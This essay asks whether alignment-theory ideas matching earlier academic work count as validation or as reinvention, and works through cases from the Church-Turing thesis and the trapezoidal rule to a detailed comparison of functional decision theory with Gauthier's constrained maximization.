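# Alignment theory and earlier academic work: when convergence is validation and when it is reinvention

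## The question and the ideas it needs

Alignment theory is theoretical work on how to make an AI system pursue what its designers intend. Most of the work relevant here is mathematics about what an idealized agent should believe, how it should choose, and how it should deal with other agents that can predict it. Philosophers, economists, control theorists and game theorists were asking much the same questions long before anyone asked them about AI. So several times an alignment theorist has proposed an idea, and someone has then pointed out that an academic published something very similar decades earlier.

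In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares proposed a new rule for rational choice. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed a version of the paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it, and he then published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). One objection was that the theory closely resembles a proposal by Justin Fisher and another in David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986). The same kinds of puzzle had motivated those proposals, but Yudkowsky and Soares mentioned neither.

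A match between an idea in alignment theory and earlier academic work can be read in two ways. It may be independent convergence, where two groups reach the same idea without either taking it from the other. If the groups have different training and purposes, perhaps the idea is a natural concept, meaning one that people tend to reach because of how the problem is built and not because they share habits or sources. The theorist could then claim some validation from the match. The other reading is that the theorist didn't look for earlier work and the match is reinvention, which means producing an idea that was already published and findable, without knowing or crediting the earlier version.

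A match with earlier work can be both validation and reinvention, and the validation even depends on the reinvention. If a theorist had studied Gauthier and then proposed Gauthier's idea, the match would be no evidence that the idea is natural. It is evidence only if the theorist hadn't studied him, even though not knowing the literature is a fault in a scholar.

### A field with few experiments

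Much of alignment theory comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded in 2000. They first aimed to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. By MIRI's own account, it began concentrating in 2013 on "agent foundations", the mathematical study of what agents are and how they reason. It moved to more engineering-heavy research in 2017, judged in 2020 that this work had largely failed, and began to prioritize policy and public communication in 2023. In 2024 MIRI parted ways with its agent foundations team. A new network applied for funding on behalf of several of the team's former members and received relatively little.

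Universities had only a small part in this. Alignment researchers post a lot of their work directly on two online forums, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. *Agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy* (2026) criticizes this habit, arguing that readers there can't easily tell loose conceptual writing from rigorous research. Some alignment work doesn't appear anywhere for years. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, another paper on functional decision theory, describes the theory as the product of "largely unpublished" dialogue between collaborators. Journal referees are supposed to ask how a paper relates to the existing literature, as Schwarz did. A forum commenter may ask this too, but nobody there is responsible for doing so.

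Researchers usually use experiments to tell whether they are making progress, but this kind of work has few. In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) explains why he plans none. He wants to understand powerful artificial agents, which don't exist yet, and he thinks building one to study it would be fatally dangerous by default. He also thinks existing models don't display what he is trying to understand, so they don't help him. Instead, he reads mathematics books and tries to state and prove theorems. The closest he comes to an experiment, he writes, is searching for papers others have already written on the ideas he is developing, or discussing those ideas with other researchers.

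A commenter on Altair's post disagreed. Humans and current AI models can both be studied, the models very cheaply, and the commenter asked why anyone should trust a theory of agency about more powerful systems if it applies to neither. Someone made the same complaint more concretely in the discussion of *Agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy*, asking why nobody had looked inside a model to check whether ChatGPT uses functional decision theory, or whether Gemini updates its beliefs the way some alignment theorists say an agent should. The complaint seems right as far as it goes. But people have mostly not run those tests, and without them opinions of the field differ wildly. In the discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, one employee called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time", though MIRI had let the team go a year earlier because it did not have enough hope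 in the research.

A match with older work is a tempting substitute for an experiment, and an argument in *Why Agent Foundations?* (Wentworth, 2022) partly supports using it as one. Wentworth says that alignment needs mathematical definitions that hold up when something optimizes hard against them. Suppose engineers build a device so that its stray radio signal has zero correlation with the secret signals inside it. An eavesdropper can still extract the secrets using higher-order statistics, because zero correlation was only a proxy for leaking nothing. If the engineers had required zero mutual information (a measure that catches every kind of statistical dependence), no eavesdropper could have learned the secrets from the radio signal. Wentworth thinks definitions of this second kind should be easy to recognize because they "show up all over the place". A theorist who believes this has reason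 to be pleased when an economist turns out to have had the same definition in 1989. Wentworth's real test, however, is mathematical and empirical proof that systems fitting the definition behave as one would expect.

### Expected utility

Decision theorists put a number, called utility, on how much an agent values an outcome. To get the expected utility of an act, list the states the world might be in, take the utility of doing the act in each state, and average these utilities, weighting each one by the probability of that state if the agent does the act:

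EU(A) = Σᵢ P(Sᵢ if A) × U(A and Sᵢ)

The standard advice is to choose the act with the highest expected utility.

An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* shows why the "if A" is there. A student reasons that studying is wasted effort if he is going to pass the exam and also if he is going to fail, so he shouldn't study. If passing is worth 100, the effort of studying subtracts 10, and studying raises his chance of passing from 40% to 80%, then studying has an expected utility of 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × (−10) = 70, against 0.4 × 100 = 40 for not studying. The student went wrong by treating the result as settled when his own act affects it.

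The meaning of "the probability of a state if the agent does the act" is less obvious, because an act can be evidence of a state without causing it. For example, if a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will land heads, but it doesn't affect the next toss.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the ordinary conditional probability, P(S | A), which reflects everything the act is evidence for. Under EDT, an agent should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. Causal decision theory (CDT) considers only what the act causes, so an agent should choose the act whose effects have the highest expected value. Allan Gibbard and William Harper drew this distinction in print in 1978, building on a suggestion Robert Stalnaker made in a 1972 letter to David Lewis. The two theories agree in the student's case, since studying is evidence of passing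 only because it helps him pass.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the twin

Two people, Ann and Beth, can't communicate, and each must cooperate or defect. In the familiar story they are prisoners, and defecting means confessing, which betrays the other. The dollar amounts below are the ones Yudkowsky and Soares use, and they stand for utility.

| | Beth cooperates | Beth defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
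| Ann cooperates | $1,000,000 each | Ann $0, Beth $1,001,000 |
| Ann defects | Ann $1,001,000, Beth $0 | $1,000 each |

Ann gets an extra $1,000 by defecting, whether Beth cooperates or defects. Defecting therefore *dominates* cooperating for Ann, and the same is true for Beth. So both defect and get $1,000 each, when they could have had a million each by both cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome where neither player can gain by changing just her own move.

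The history of this game is itself a case of several people arriving at the same idea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the game is usually credited to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row in early 1950. Albert Tucker added the story about the prisoners. Howard Raiffa took an interest in the same game at around the same time. John Nash's 1950 dissertation also includes a game with this structure, as the second of six examples, but he didn't single it out.

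Now suppose Beth is Ann's psychological twin. She thinks the way Ann does, and both of them know it, but they are still in separate rooms. Does this change what Ann should do?

Under CDT it doesn't, because Ann's choice has no effect on Beth's. Let *p* be the probability that Beth cooperates, which is the same whatever Ann does. Then cooperating is worth 1,000,000*p* to Ann, and defecting is worth 1,001,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*), which equals 1,000,000*p* + 1,000. Defecting is therefore worth $1,000 more for every value of *p*.

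Under EDT it matters, because Ann's own choice is strong evidence about Beth's. Suppose that twins choose alike 99% of the time. Cooperating then has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and defecting has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so Ann should cooperate. With these payoffs, she should cooperate even if the twins are much less alike, as long as the chance that their choices match is above 50.05%.

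### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick published this puzzle in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb, who had thought of it. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. She may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A reliable predictor has already predicted her choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected her to take only that box, and left the box empty if it expected her to take both.

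The four possible outcomes have the same payoffs as Ann's. If the agent takes one box, she gets $1,000,000 if the predictor expected that and $0 if the predictor expected her to take both. If the agent takes both, she gets $1,001,000 or $1,000 in the same two cases. Lewis pointed out in 1979 that the dilemma with a twin is a Newcomb problem for each player, with the twin as the predictor, and the arithmetic is the same. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, EDT favors taking one box, because the expected payoff is $990,000, compared with $11,000 for taking both. CDT favors taking both, because the money is already in the box or not, and two boxes always hold $1,000 more than one.

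The main argument for taking one box is that people who do so mostly end up rich. Causal decision theorists usually reply that the puzzle rewards irrationality, and that even the millionaire would have done better by taking both boxes. They also offer a case against EDT, in which smoking doesn't cause cancer but a certain lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. An agent who follows EDT will refuse to smoke because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, although refusing does nothing for her health. Schwarz notes that, according to defenders of EDT, the theory would really give that advice only in very unusual circumstances.

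The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a compromise. A causal decision theorist can grant that it is rational to cultivate a *disposition* to take one box in advance, because a predictor will notice the disposition and fill the box. She can still hold that taking one box is irrational when she makes the choice. It is odd to call a disposition rational when the act it leads to is irrational, and both Gauthier and functional decision theorists reject this position.

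### Four questions for each case

This report examines four cases in which alignment theory resembles earlier academic work. Functional decision theory resembles Gauthier's constrained maximization. Infra-Bayesianism resembles maxmin expected utility. Quantilizers resemble KL-regularized control and some measures of tail risk. Alignment theorists' work on cooperation between programs that read each other's code resembles program equilibrium in game theory.

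It is often hard to establish whether the later work was independent, particularly when a theory developed in unpublished conversation. Two people who never read each other may also have learned from the same textbook. Some later work openly draws on earlier work. For example, the introduction to *Infra-Bayesianism* presents the theory as building on "imprecise probability", an older body of work.

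The next question is whether the two ideas are equivalent, overlapping or only alike in spirit. They are equivalent if one can translate each into the other and get the same choices in every problem. For example, Brian Skyrms and David Lewis wrote different-looking formulas for expected utility in causal decision theory in the early 1980s, but the formulas are equivalent under one assumption about how to expand a term. Ideas overlap if they agree on some problems and disagree on others, as causal and evidential decision theory do. Ideas that are only alike in spirit share little more than a motive or a central puzzle.

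It matters who acknowledged the likeness and when, for example whether the theorist did so in the first draft or a stranger did years later. It also matters how detailed the acknowledgment is. In the public version of their paper, Yudkowsky and Soares name Gauthier as one of six authors in a single sentence about ideas "reminiscent of" theirs.

The last question is what the later version added and what it missed. A theorist who comes to an old idea from a new direction may prove something new about it, or use it in a way its first author never considered. But an old idea usually has a record of objections, repairs and counterexamples, and a theorist who doesn't know the earlier work won't know those either.

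## Two precedents: computability in 1936 and the trapezoidal rule in 1994

The best-known case in which convergence seems to validate an idea comes from mathematical logic. In the mid-1930s, logicians in Princeton, Cambridge and New York proposed exact definitions of what can be computed. Some looked very different from each other, but they all turned out to cover the same functions.

The logicians wanted a definition because of a famous problem that David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann posed in 1928. They asked for a method that would decide whether any given formula of first-order logic (the logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some") is provable, and they expected one to exist. Someone who found such a method could simply present it, but proving that none exists requires saying exactly what counts as a method. *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes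 the informal idea of an "effective" method as a finite list of exact instructions that a person with pencil and paper could follow to an answer in finitely many steps, without insight or ingenuity. "Insight" isn't a mathematical term, so nobody could use this idea to prove anything about all effective methods.

### Four definitions

Alonzo Church, at Princeton, worked with his student Stephen Kleene on the λ-calculus, a notation in which everything, including numbers, is a formula. The number 3, for example, is a formula for applying a given function three times. A function on the positive integers is *λ-definable* if there is a formula that, when applied to the formula for any number, becomes the formula for the function's value at that number after repeated substitutions.

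Kurt Gödel defined the *general recursive* functions in lectures at Princeton in 1934, building on a suggestion from Jacques Herbrand. A function is general recursive if a finite set of equations fixes all its values, and one can derive each value by putting numbers in for variables and swapping equals for equals. Two equations are enough for addition, if S(x) means the next number after x:

x + 1 = S(x)

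x + S(y) = S(x + y)

From these one can derive that 2 + 2 = 2 + S(1) = S(2 + 1) = S(3) = 4.

Alan Turing, at Cambridge, imagined a machine with a finite number of internal states that reads a tape one square at a time. The symbol on the square and the machine's current state determine what it writes, which way it moves and what state it goes into next. Turing defined a function as computable if some machine of this kind computes it. Emil Post, in New York, described a worker who moves along a row of boxes, making and erasing marks according to fixed directions. Post's system is very close to a Turing machine.

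Church (1936), in *An Unsolvable Problem of Elementary Number Theory*, proposed defining effectively calculable functions as the λ-definable functions or, equivalently, the general recursive functions. He credited the proof of this equivalence mainly to Kleene, and partly to himself and J. B. Rosser. Turing heard of Church's proposal while preparing his own paper, and quickly proved that his machines compute exactly the λ-definable functions. Post said only that he expected his formulation to be equivalent to the Princeton definitions. Church and Turing each concluded that Hilbert's problem has no solution, and both published in 1936, Church a few months earlier.

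The claim that every function with an effective method belongs to this class is now called the Church-Turing thesis. The converse is easy to show, because a person can work through a Turing machine's program by rote. But the thesis isn't an ordinary theorem, because "effective method" is an informal idea. Post complained that Church had disguised a hypothesis as a definition, which "blinds us to the need of its continual verification".

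### Why Gödel was not persuaded

Church wrote in a footnote that the equivalence of two such different and equally natural definitions strengthened his other reasons for the proposal. Robin Gandy, Turing's student and friend, called this the "argument by confluence" in *The Confluence of Ideas in 1936* (1988). The argument is stronger now than it was in 1936, because logicians have since tried many other definitions, and every exact characterization of effective calculability has defined the same class of functions.

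When Church suggested λ-definability to Gödel around March 1934, Gödel rejected it as "thoroughly unsatisfactory". Church then restated the thesis in terms of Gödel's own recursive functions, and Kleene proved that the two definitions were equivalent. According to *The Interplay Between Computability and Incomputability* (Soare, 2008), Gödel still did not accept the thesis at the start of 1936. He later said he had not been sure his own definition covered every possible kind of recursion. If it didn't, the equivalence would only mean that λ-definability left out the same functions.

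This was a reasonable worry, because a natural definition had already turned out to be too narrow. The *primitive recursive* functions, which Thoralf Skolem introduced in 1923, use a restricted kind of recursion. They include addition, multiplication and most of the functions in ordinary arithmetic. But in 1928 Ackermann described a function that isn't primitive recursive, even though a person can calculate it by an effective method. The primitive recursive functions also have several equivalent definitions. For example, they are exactly the functions computable by programs in which the number of repetitions of each loop is fixed before the loop starts. So several definitions agree on a class that leaves out some computable functions.

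Later critics made the same objection in general terms. Georg Kreisel asked in 1965 what rules out a systematic error that affects all the definitions. Elliott Mendelson, more mildly, called the argument "not conclusive" because the equivalent definitions might all capture something related to effective computability but not identical to it.

Turing argued differently. He started with a person doing a calculation and listed what he took to be the essential features of this activity. The person writes symbols on squared paper and can tell apart only finitely many kinds of symbol. She can see only a limited number of squares at once, and each time she looks elsewhere, she moves her attention by at most some fixed distance. Her next step depends only on the symbols in view and her state of mind, and only finitely many states of mind matter. Each elementary step changes at most one symbol.

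Turing then described a machine with the same limits, which can see several squares of its tape at once and move several squares in one step. He argued that it can do the work of any such person. An ordinary Turing machine, which looks at one square at a time, can do whatever this machine does by taking more steps. So if the list of features is right, a Turing machine can do any calculation that a person can do by rote.

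Turing defended the comparison between a person's state of mind and a setting of a machine. After every step, he argued, the person could write down what to do next, so that she could stop and someone else could continue from her note. The calculation would then not depend on anything in her head. Gandy thought the weak spot was the move from two-dimensional paper to a one-dimensional tape, which he said Turing had argued "much too briefly".

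Gödel accepted this analysis. He wrote to Kreisel in 1968, "I was completely convinced only by Turing's paper." Church granted, in a review of Turing's paper, that Turing's definition made its link to the ordinary idea of an effective method immediately evident.

The agreement was still decent evidence that the class isn't an accident of one notation, because each new definition was another chance to find a calculable function outside the class, and nobody found one. It was much weaker evidence against a blind spot that all the logicians shared. Turing's analysis is stronger evidence on that point because its premises are about people calculating. The equivalence proofs were also useful even if agreement isn't treated as evidence. Once Turing had shown that his machines compute exactly the λ-definable functions, his argument also supported Church's definition, which had lacked a convincing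 argument of its own.

Gödel also came to care about robustness, though Turing had already convinced him by then. In 1946 he praised Turing's concept for giving an absolute definition, one that doesn't depend on the formalism chosen. He meant that moving to a stronger formal system makes new statements provable but doesn't make any new functions computable.

### How independent the authors were

The two Princeton definitions were not independent. According to Zach's *Kurt Gödel and Computability Theory*, Church and Kleene learned of Gödel's 1931 incompleteness paper from a talk by John von Neumann that autumn and studied it immediately. They and Rosser relied heavily on Gödel's technique of coding formulas as numbers. All three attended Gödel's 1934 lectures, and Church acknowledges in his paper that those lectures suggested its definition of a recursive function.

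Still, the λ-calculus and the recursive functions started out with different purposes. Church designed his system as a new foundation for mathematics that would avoid the known paradoxes. Kleene and Rosser proved it inconsistent, and the λ-calculus is what remains without the logical axioms. Soare reports that in 1931 Church knew only that the function that adds one was λ-definable. Kleene then showed that one familiar function after another was λ-definable too, which led Church to his thesis. So Kleene's equivalence proof was a real discovery, even though everyone involved had been in the same lecture room. The proof would be just as valid if Church had copied the whole idea from Gödel. Influence between them matters only when the agreement is used as evidence that they had captured what "computable" meant.

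Turing was much further from the others. He learned of Hilbert's problem in 1935 from Max Newman's lectures at Cambridge, and showed Newman his solution in April 1936. The London Mathematical Society was reluctant to publish it because Church had already submitted similar work, and Newman had to persuade the society that Turing's was different enough. Even so, Turing and the Princeton group were both working on Hilbert's problem, and Turing also drew on Gödel. His universal machine, which can imitate any other machine from a coded description, depends on the kind of coding Gödel used. Post worked independently of Turing, but he knew what Church and Kleene had done.

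The four definitions came from only about two separate lines of work, Princeton's and Turing's, and Gödel had influenced both. The agreement between those two is the most impressive part of the case, because they had the least contact and their definitions were very different.

### The area under a curve

Turing also provides a small example of plain reinvention. Before his work on computability, he proved the central limit theorem, which explains why sums of many random quantities tend to follow a bell curve, without knowing that others had already proved it. King's College, Cambridge, elected him a Fellow as a result. The proof was good evidence of his talent, though mathematicians already knew the theorem was true.

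A more notorious case appeared in the medical journal *Diabetes Care*. To test how a patient handles glucose, doctors take several blood samples after a sugary drink and plot the readings against time. The area under the curve summarizes how high the glucose went and for how long. *A mathematical model for the determination of total area under glucose tolerance* (Tai, 1994) presented "Tai's Model" for calculating this area. The method divides the area into rectangles and triangles and adds up their areas.

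Here is the method on an invented curve with three points:

| Minutes after the drink | Glucose (mg/dL) |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 90 |
| 60 | 150 |
| 120 | 110 |

In the first hour, the rectangle under the lower reading has an area of 60 × 90 = 5,400, and the triangle on top of it has an area of ½ × 60 × 60 = 1,800. In the second hour, the corresponding areas are 60 × 110 = 6,600 and ½ × 60 × 40 = 1,200. The total area is 15,000.

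Now write *h* for the time between two samples and *y*₁ and *y*₂ for the readings, with *y*₁ the lower one. The rectangle and triangle together are

h·y₁ + ½h(y₂ − y₁) = h(y₁ + y₂)/2

The right-hand side is the area of a trapezoid. Adding up the trapezoids for the same data gives 60 × (90 + 150)/2 + 60 × (150 + 110)/2 = 7,200 + 7,800 = 15,000. This method is the trapezoidal rule, which calculus textbooks teach as one of the simplest ways to approximate an integral.

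Later that year the journal printed critical letters from readers, including one by Monaco and Anderson titled "Tai's Formula Is the Trapezoidal Rule". Tai replied that she had worked the method out herself in 1981, and that she published it because colleagues who were using it wanted something to cite. If so, this was an honest independent rediscovery, and it was useful to her colleagues. They may well have needed the help, since Allison, Paultre and colleagues (1995) wrote in *The use of areas under curves in diabetes research* that recent articles suggested many investigators were unclear about such areas, including how to calculate them. But a textbook would have helped just as much. *Diabetes Care* is a refereed journal, so formal review failed here to catch the kind of overlap that Schwarz caught when he refereed the paper on functional decision theory.

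The trapezoidal rule is correct no matter who worked it out or when. If glucose moves in a straight line between samples, the area in the example is exactly 15,000. Tai's working it out independently doesn't make the rule more credible, because a line of geometry already proves it. But nobody could prove that Church's definition matched the informal idea of computability, so independent agreement could count as evidence that it did.

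The two cases also differ in how much work it takes to establish the match. Kleene and Turing had to prove theorems to show that substitution in formulas, derivation from equations and movements along a tape give the same functions. Those theorems were new knowledge, and they let logicians use whichever definition suited a problem. One line of algebra turns Tai's formula into the textbook one, and we learn nothing more from having both.

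Tai missed the error analysis that textbooks give alongside the trapezoidal rule. Near a peak, where the curve bends downward, straight lines between samples pass below it, so the rule underestimates the area. For a smooth curve, halving the time between samples cuts the error to roughly a quarter. Tai tested her model by comparing its totals with areas measured graphically, although mathematicians had long since worked out how large the error could be.

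Turing, by contrast, had dealt with the overlap by the time his paper came out. In the introduction to *On Computable Numbers*, Turing (1936) writes that Church's effective calculability is equivalent to his own computability "but is very differently defined", and he outlines the proof in the appendix.

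## Functional decision theory and Gauthier's constrained maximization

Turing had worked out how his definition of computability related to Church's by the time he published. Yudkowsky and Soares didn't work out how functional decision theory relates to Gauthier's constrained maximization, although both theories are definite enough to compare. The theories agree about most of the well-known puzzles, for similar reasons. They can disagree when an agent adopts a good policy and is then unlucky.

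### Constrained maximization

Gauthier wanted to show that a self-interested person can have good reason to keep an agreement even when she would gain by breaking it. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986) he compares two dispositions. A *straightforward maximizer* does whatever serves her best given what she expects others to do, so she defects in a prisoner's dilemma. A *constrained maximizer* keeps to fair cooperative arrangements with people she believes are constrained maximizers too, as long as she expects to do better than if nobody cooperated. With anyone else, she behaves like a straightforward maximizer.

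This disposition would have little point if nobody could see it. Gauthier assumes that people are *translucent*, which Koons (1994) explains as each person having a reasonably good chance of identifying another person's type.

Suppose people meet in pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma once. Exploiting a cooperator is worth 1, being exploited 0, mutual non-cooperation u₁, and mutual cooperation u₂, which is higher than u₁. A fraction r of the population are constrained maximizers, and the rest are straightforward maximizers. When two constrained maximizers meet, they recognize each other and cooperate with probability p. When a constrained maximizer meets a straightforward one, the straightforward one fools and exploits her with probability q. Otherwise, nobody cooperates and both get u₁.

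Compared with getting u₁, a constrained maximizer gains u₂ − u₁ when she cooperates with someone, and loses u₁ when someone exploits her. A straightforward maximizer gains 1 − u₁ when she exploits someone. Their expected utilities are therefore

EU(constrained) = u₁ + r·p·(u₂ − u₁) − (1 − r)·q·u₁

EU(straightforward) = u₁ + r·q·(1 − u₁)

The first is larger when

p/q > (1 − u₁)/(u₂ − u₁) + (1 − r)·u₁/(r·(u₂ − u₁))

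If u₁ is 1/3, u₂ is 2/3 and half the population is constrained, the right-hand side is 2 + 1 = 3, so constraint has the higher expected utility if p is more than three times q. If only one person in ten is constrained, the threshold rises to 11. The first term is always above 1, because exploiting someone yields more utility than cooperating, so constraint can be the better choice only if p is larger than q.

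Whether to be a constrained maximizer therefore depends on the people one interacts with. Mintoff, in *Gauthier on Rational Cooperation*, states both conditions in words: others must be cooperative enough, and people must know enough about how others are disposed to behave. In *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, Franssen (1994) refined the model by allowing for accidental exploitation, then argued that it works only for a single actor joining a population of simple rule-followers. If everyone chooses a disposition at the same time, no one can treat r as fixed.

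The inequality shows only that the disposition is worth having. Gauthier also needed the claim that once someone has rationally acquired the disposition, it is rational for her to act on it. MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* clearly separates out this second claim, which was the focus of most later debate about Gauthier.

### Choosing the output of a function

An agent using functional decision theory (FDT) treats her choice as the output of a mathematical function that takes her beliefs and goals and returns an action, and she asks which output would be best. Suppose Ann is in a prisoner's dilemma with her twin Beth, who is running the same function. When Ann imagines the function returning "defect", she imagines both of them defecting, which is worse for her than both cooperating, so she cooperates.

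Yudkowsky and Soares write this as a small change to causal decision theory (CDT). Let V be the value of the outcome, x what the agent has observed, P her probabilities and G a graph of what depends on what. The operator *do*, which they take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sets one variable by hand, updates everything downstream of it in the graph, and leaves the rest alone. An agent should then choose the action *a* that maximizes

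- in CDT: E(V | do(ACT = a), x)
- in FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

In CDT the agent intervenes on her own physical act. In FDT she intervenes on the output of her decision function, and everything that depends on that output changes too, including accurate predictions made earlier.

Yudkowsky and Soares call this kind of dependence *subjunctive dependence*. Two working calculators will both return 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither affects the other, because both outputs depend on the same sum. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colors are merely correlated. Similarly, a prediction based on a model of the agent depends on her decision function, but the lesion in the smoking case doesn't. An FDT agent can therefore take one box in Newcomb's problem and still smoke.

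A function has its outputs by logical necessity, so when Ann imagines the function returning "defect" although it returns "cooperate", she is doing something like imagining that 6288 + 1048 is 3159. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that no one has a satisfactory account of how to reason from a mathematical falsehood, and they call this functional decision theory's main drawback compared with CDT. Their formula takes the right graph as given. They suggest that the problem is technical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false.

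Schwarz answered that mathematicians who suppose a falsehood accept whatever follows from it, and everything follows from a contradiction. By that standard, if FDT recommended two boxes, the opaque box would be empty, and it would also contain a million dollars and a round square. He asked why the agent shouldn't instead suppose something that could be true, such as "I am the kind of agent who takes two boxes here". That change would make FDT much more like Gauthier's theory. Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a related variant, in which the agent asks what would happen if she used a different function. They rejected it because the predictor is predicting her actual function, so she would still have to imagine the predictor responding as if that function behaved differently.

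### How much the theories share

Some of the overlap is exact. Suppose that an FDT agent plays the prisoner's dilemma with Gauthier's payoffs against a partner who runs nearly the same function, so that their choices match with probability m. Cooperating is worth m·u₂, and defecting is worth (1 − m) + m·u₁. She should cooperate when

m/(1 − m) > 1/(u₂ − u₁)

Gauthier's threshold reduces to the same expression, 1/(u₂ − u₁), when half the population is constrained. With u₁ = 1/3 and u₂ = 2/3, both thresholds equal 3, which for the FDT agent means a match at least 75% of the time. In both calculations, the agent weighs the gain from mutual cooperation against two kinds of mismatch, one where her partner exploits her and one where she exploits her partner. The formulas differ for any other value of r, the constrained fraction of the population, because Gauthier's agent must account for how many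 exploiters there are, while the FDT agent considers only her own partner.

The theories also agree about promises that nobody can enforce. In Parfit's hitchhiker problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, a driver finds someone dying in the desert and offers her a lift if she will pay $1,000 on reaching the city. The driver can't enforce payment but can tell with 99% accuracy whether the promise is a lie. An agent following CDT or evidential decision theory (EDT) would not pay once she was safe, so the driver leaves her to die. An FDT agent would pay, so the driver rescues her.

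Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994) gives a milder example with the same structure. A farmer needs a neighbor's help with next week's harvest, and the neighbor will help only if he expects help in return a week later. The farmer is about to retire to Florida, so his reputation doesn't matter, and he can't deceive the neighbor. If he thinks it will be irrational to return the help, he can't sincerely promise to, and he harvests alone. Gauthier concludes that returning the help is rational, because it belongs to the best course of action the farmer can choose.

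Gauthier and the functional decision theorists use the same argument. Gauthier discusses Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which a rich scholar will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you sincerely intend to drink a toxin the next morning that will make you ill for a day. You keep the money whether or not you drink. Gauthier points out that you would gladly spend the night strapped to a couch with a tube in your mouth if that were the only way to convince the scholar. He concludes that it must be rational to make up your mind to drink, which gets you the same million without the bad night. Yudkowsky and Soares argue similarly that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act in advance, it is rational to act predictably as though one had.

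But the theories evaluate different things. In 1986 Gauthier evaluated a disposition, and by 1994 he was evaluating a plan, which included both forming an intention and carrying it out. A disposition or a plan belongs to one person, while FDT evaluates a function, which can run in many places. Two copies of an FDT agent can therefore cooperate without having observed each other, whereas constrained maximizers have to recognize each other first.

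FDT also applies where there is nobody to cooperate with, and a disposition to keep fair agreements is no help. In one of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, Death has perfectly predicted whether the agent will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and will be waiting there. Fleeing to Aleppo costs $1,000. The FDT agent sees that fleeing can't save her, so she stays in Damascus and keeps the money.

FDT's wider scope can also be a disadvantage. In an example from Schwarz, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT's output had been "don't have children", he probably wouldn't exist. Since he would rather exist miserably than not at all, under FDT he should have children. He would avoid this misery if he considered only the effects of his own disposition, which did not influence his father's choice.

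Gauthier applies the idea of fairness to agreements, while Yudkowsky and Soares apply it to decision problems. Gauthier's constrained maximizer doesn't accept every cooperative scheme, and much of his book is a theory of which bargains are fair. Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in it, and they claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in all fair problems. They offer no theory of how two FDT agents should divide the gains when there are several ways to cooperate.

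### With the letter in hand

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who has information that would cost both her and the agent $1,000,000 if it came out. She has written a program that will publish it unless the agent wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program once it is running, so she runs it only if she predicts that the agent will pay.

Suppose the blackmailer wrongly predicts payment from 0.09% of agents who would refuse. An agent who would pay always gets the blackmail letter and loses $1,000. An agent who would refuse gets the letter only by mistake, and so loses 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average. Refusing is the better policy by $100, and is better at any error rate below 0.1%.

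Now suppose that the letter has arrived. Under CDT and EDT the agent pays, since losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. Under FDT she considers what the function should return when given a letter, rather than reasoning from the fact that she has received one. In the hypothetical where it returns "refuse", the letter almost certainly never comes. So she compares $900 with $1,000 and refuses, although she knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that refusing will cost her $1,000,000.

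Gauthier's 1994 paper deals with assurances and threats that an agent makes, and mentions policies of resisting threats only in passing, but its criterion is general enough to apply here. Gauthier had noticed that a rational person shouldn't keep every commitment, so he has the agent compare how she will do if she keeps the commitment with how she would have done if she had never made one. If keeping it is worse, the commitment has turned out to be foolish, and she should do whatever is now best. For example, if you promise to meet someone tomorrow but forgot that you have an important interview then, you should break the promise. If you offer $100 for something whose owner would have taken $50, you should still pay, because the deal leaves you better off than no deal.

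Once the letter has arrived, an agent whose policy is to refuse blackmail will lose $1,000,000 if she keeps to her policy. Without the policy she would have received the letter anyway, paid, and lost $1,000. By Gauthier's criterion she should drop the policy and pay. MacIntosh (2022) reads the 1994 paper the same way, and adds that on this view it is never rational to form an intention that one expects to be worse off for carrying out. An agent who follows Gauthier therefore can't sincerely resolve to refuse even if the predictor errs and sends her the letter. A good predictor will foresee that she would pay, and will send the letter, so she loses $1,000, while the FDT agent loses $900 on average.

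Gauthier accepted losses of this kind. He wrote that a rational agent can't sincerely make an "apocalyptic" threat, one that would bring disaster on her if it failed, even when making it would give her the best expected outcome. But he thought a standing policy could justify an act that left the agent worse off than the alternative. Suppose that a policy of refusing has already deterred 1,000 blackmailers, who would each have taken $1,000. The policy has saved the agent $1,000,000, which is slightly more than the extra $999,000 it costs her to refuse today. She is still better off than if she had never adopted it, so Gauthier's criterion allows her to refuse. The FDT agent would refuse even if the policy had not yet saved her anything.

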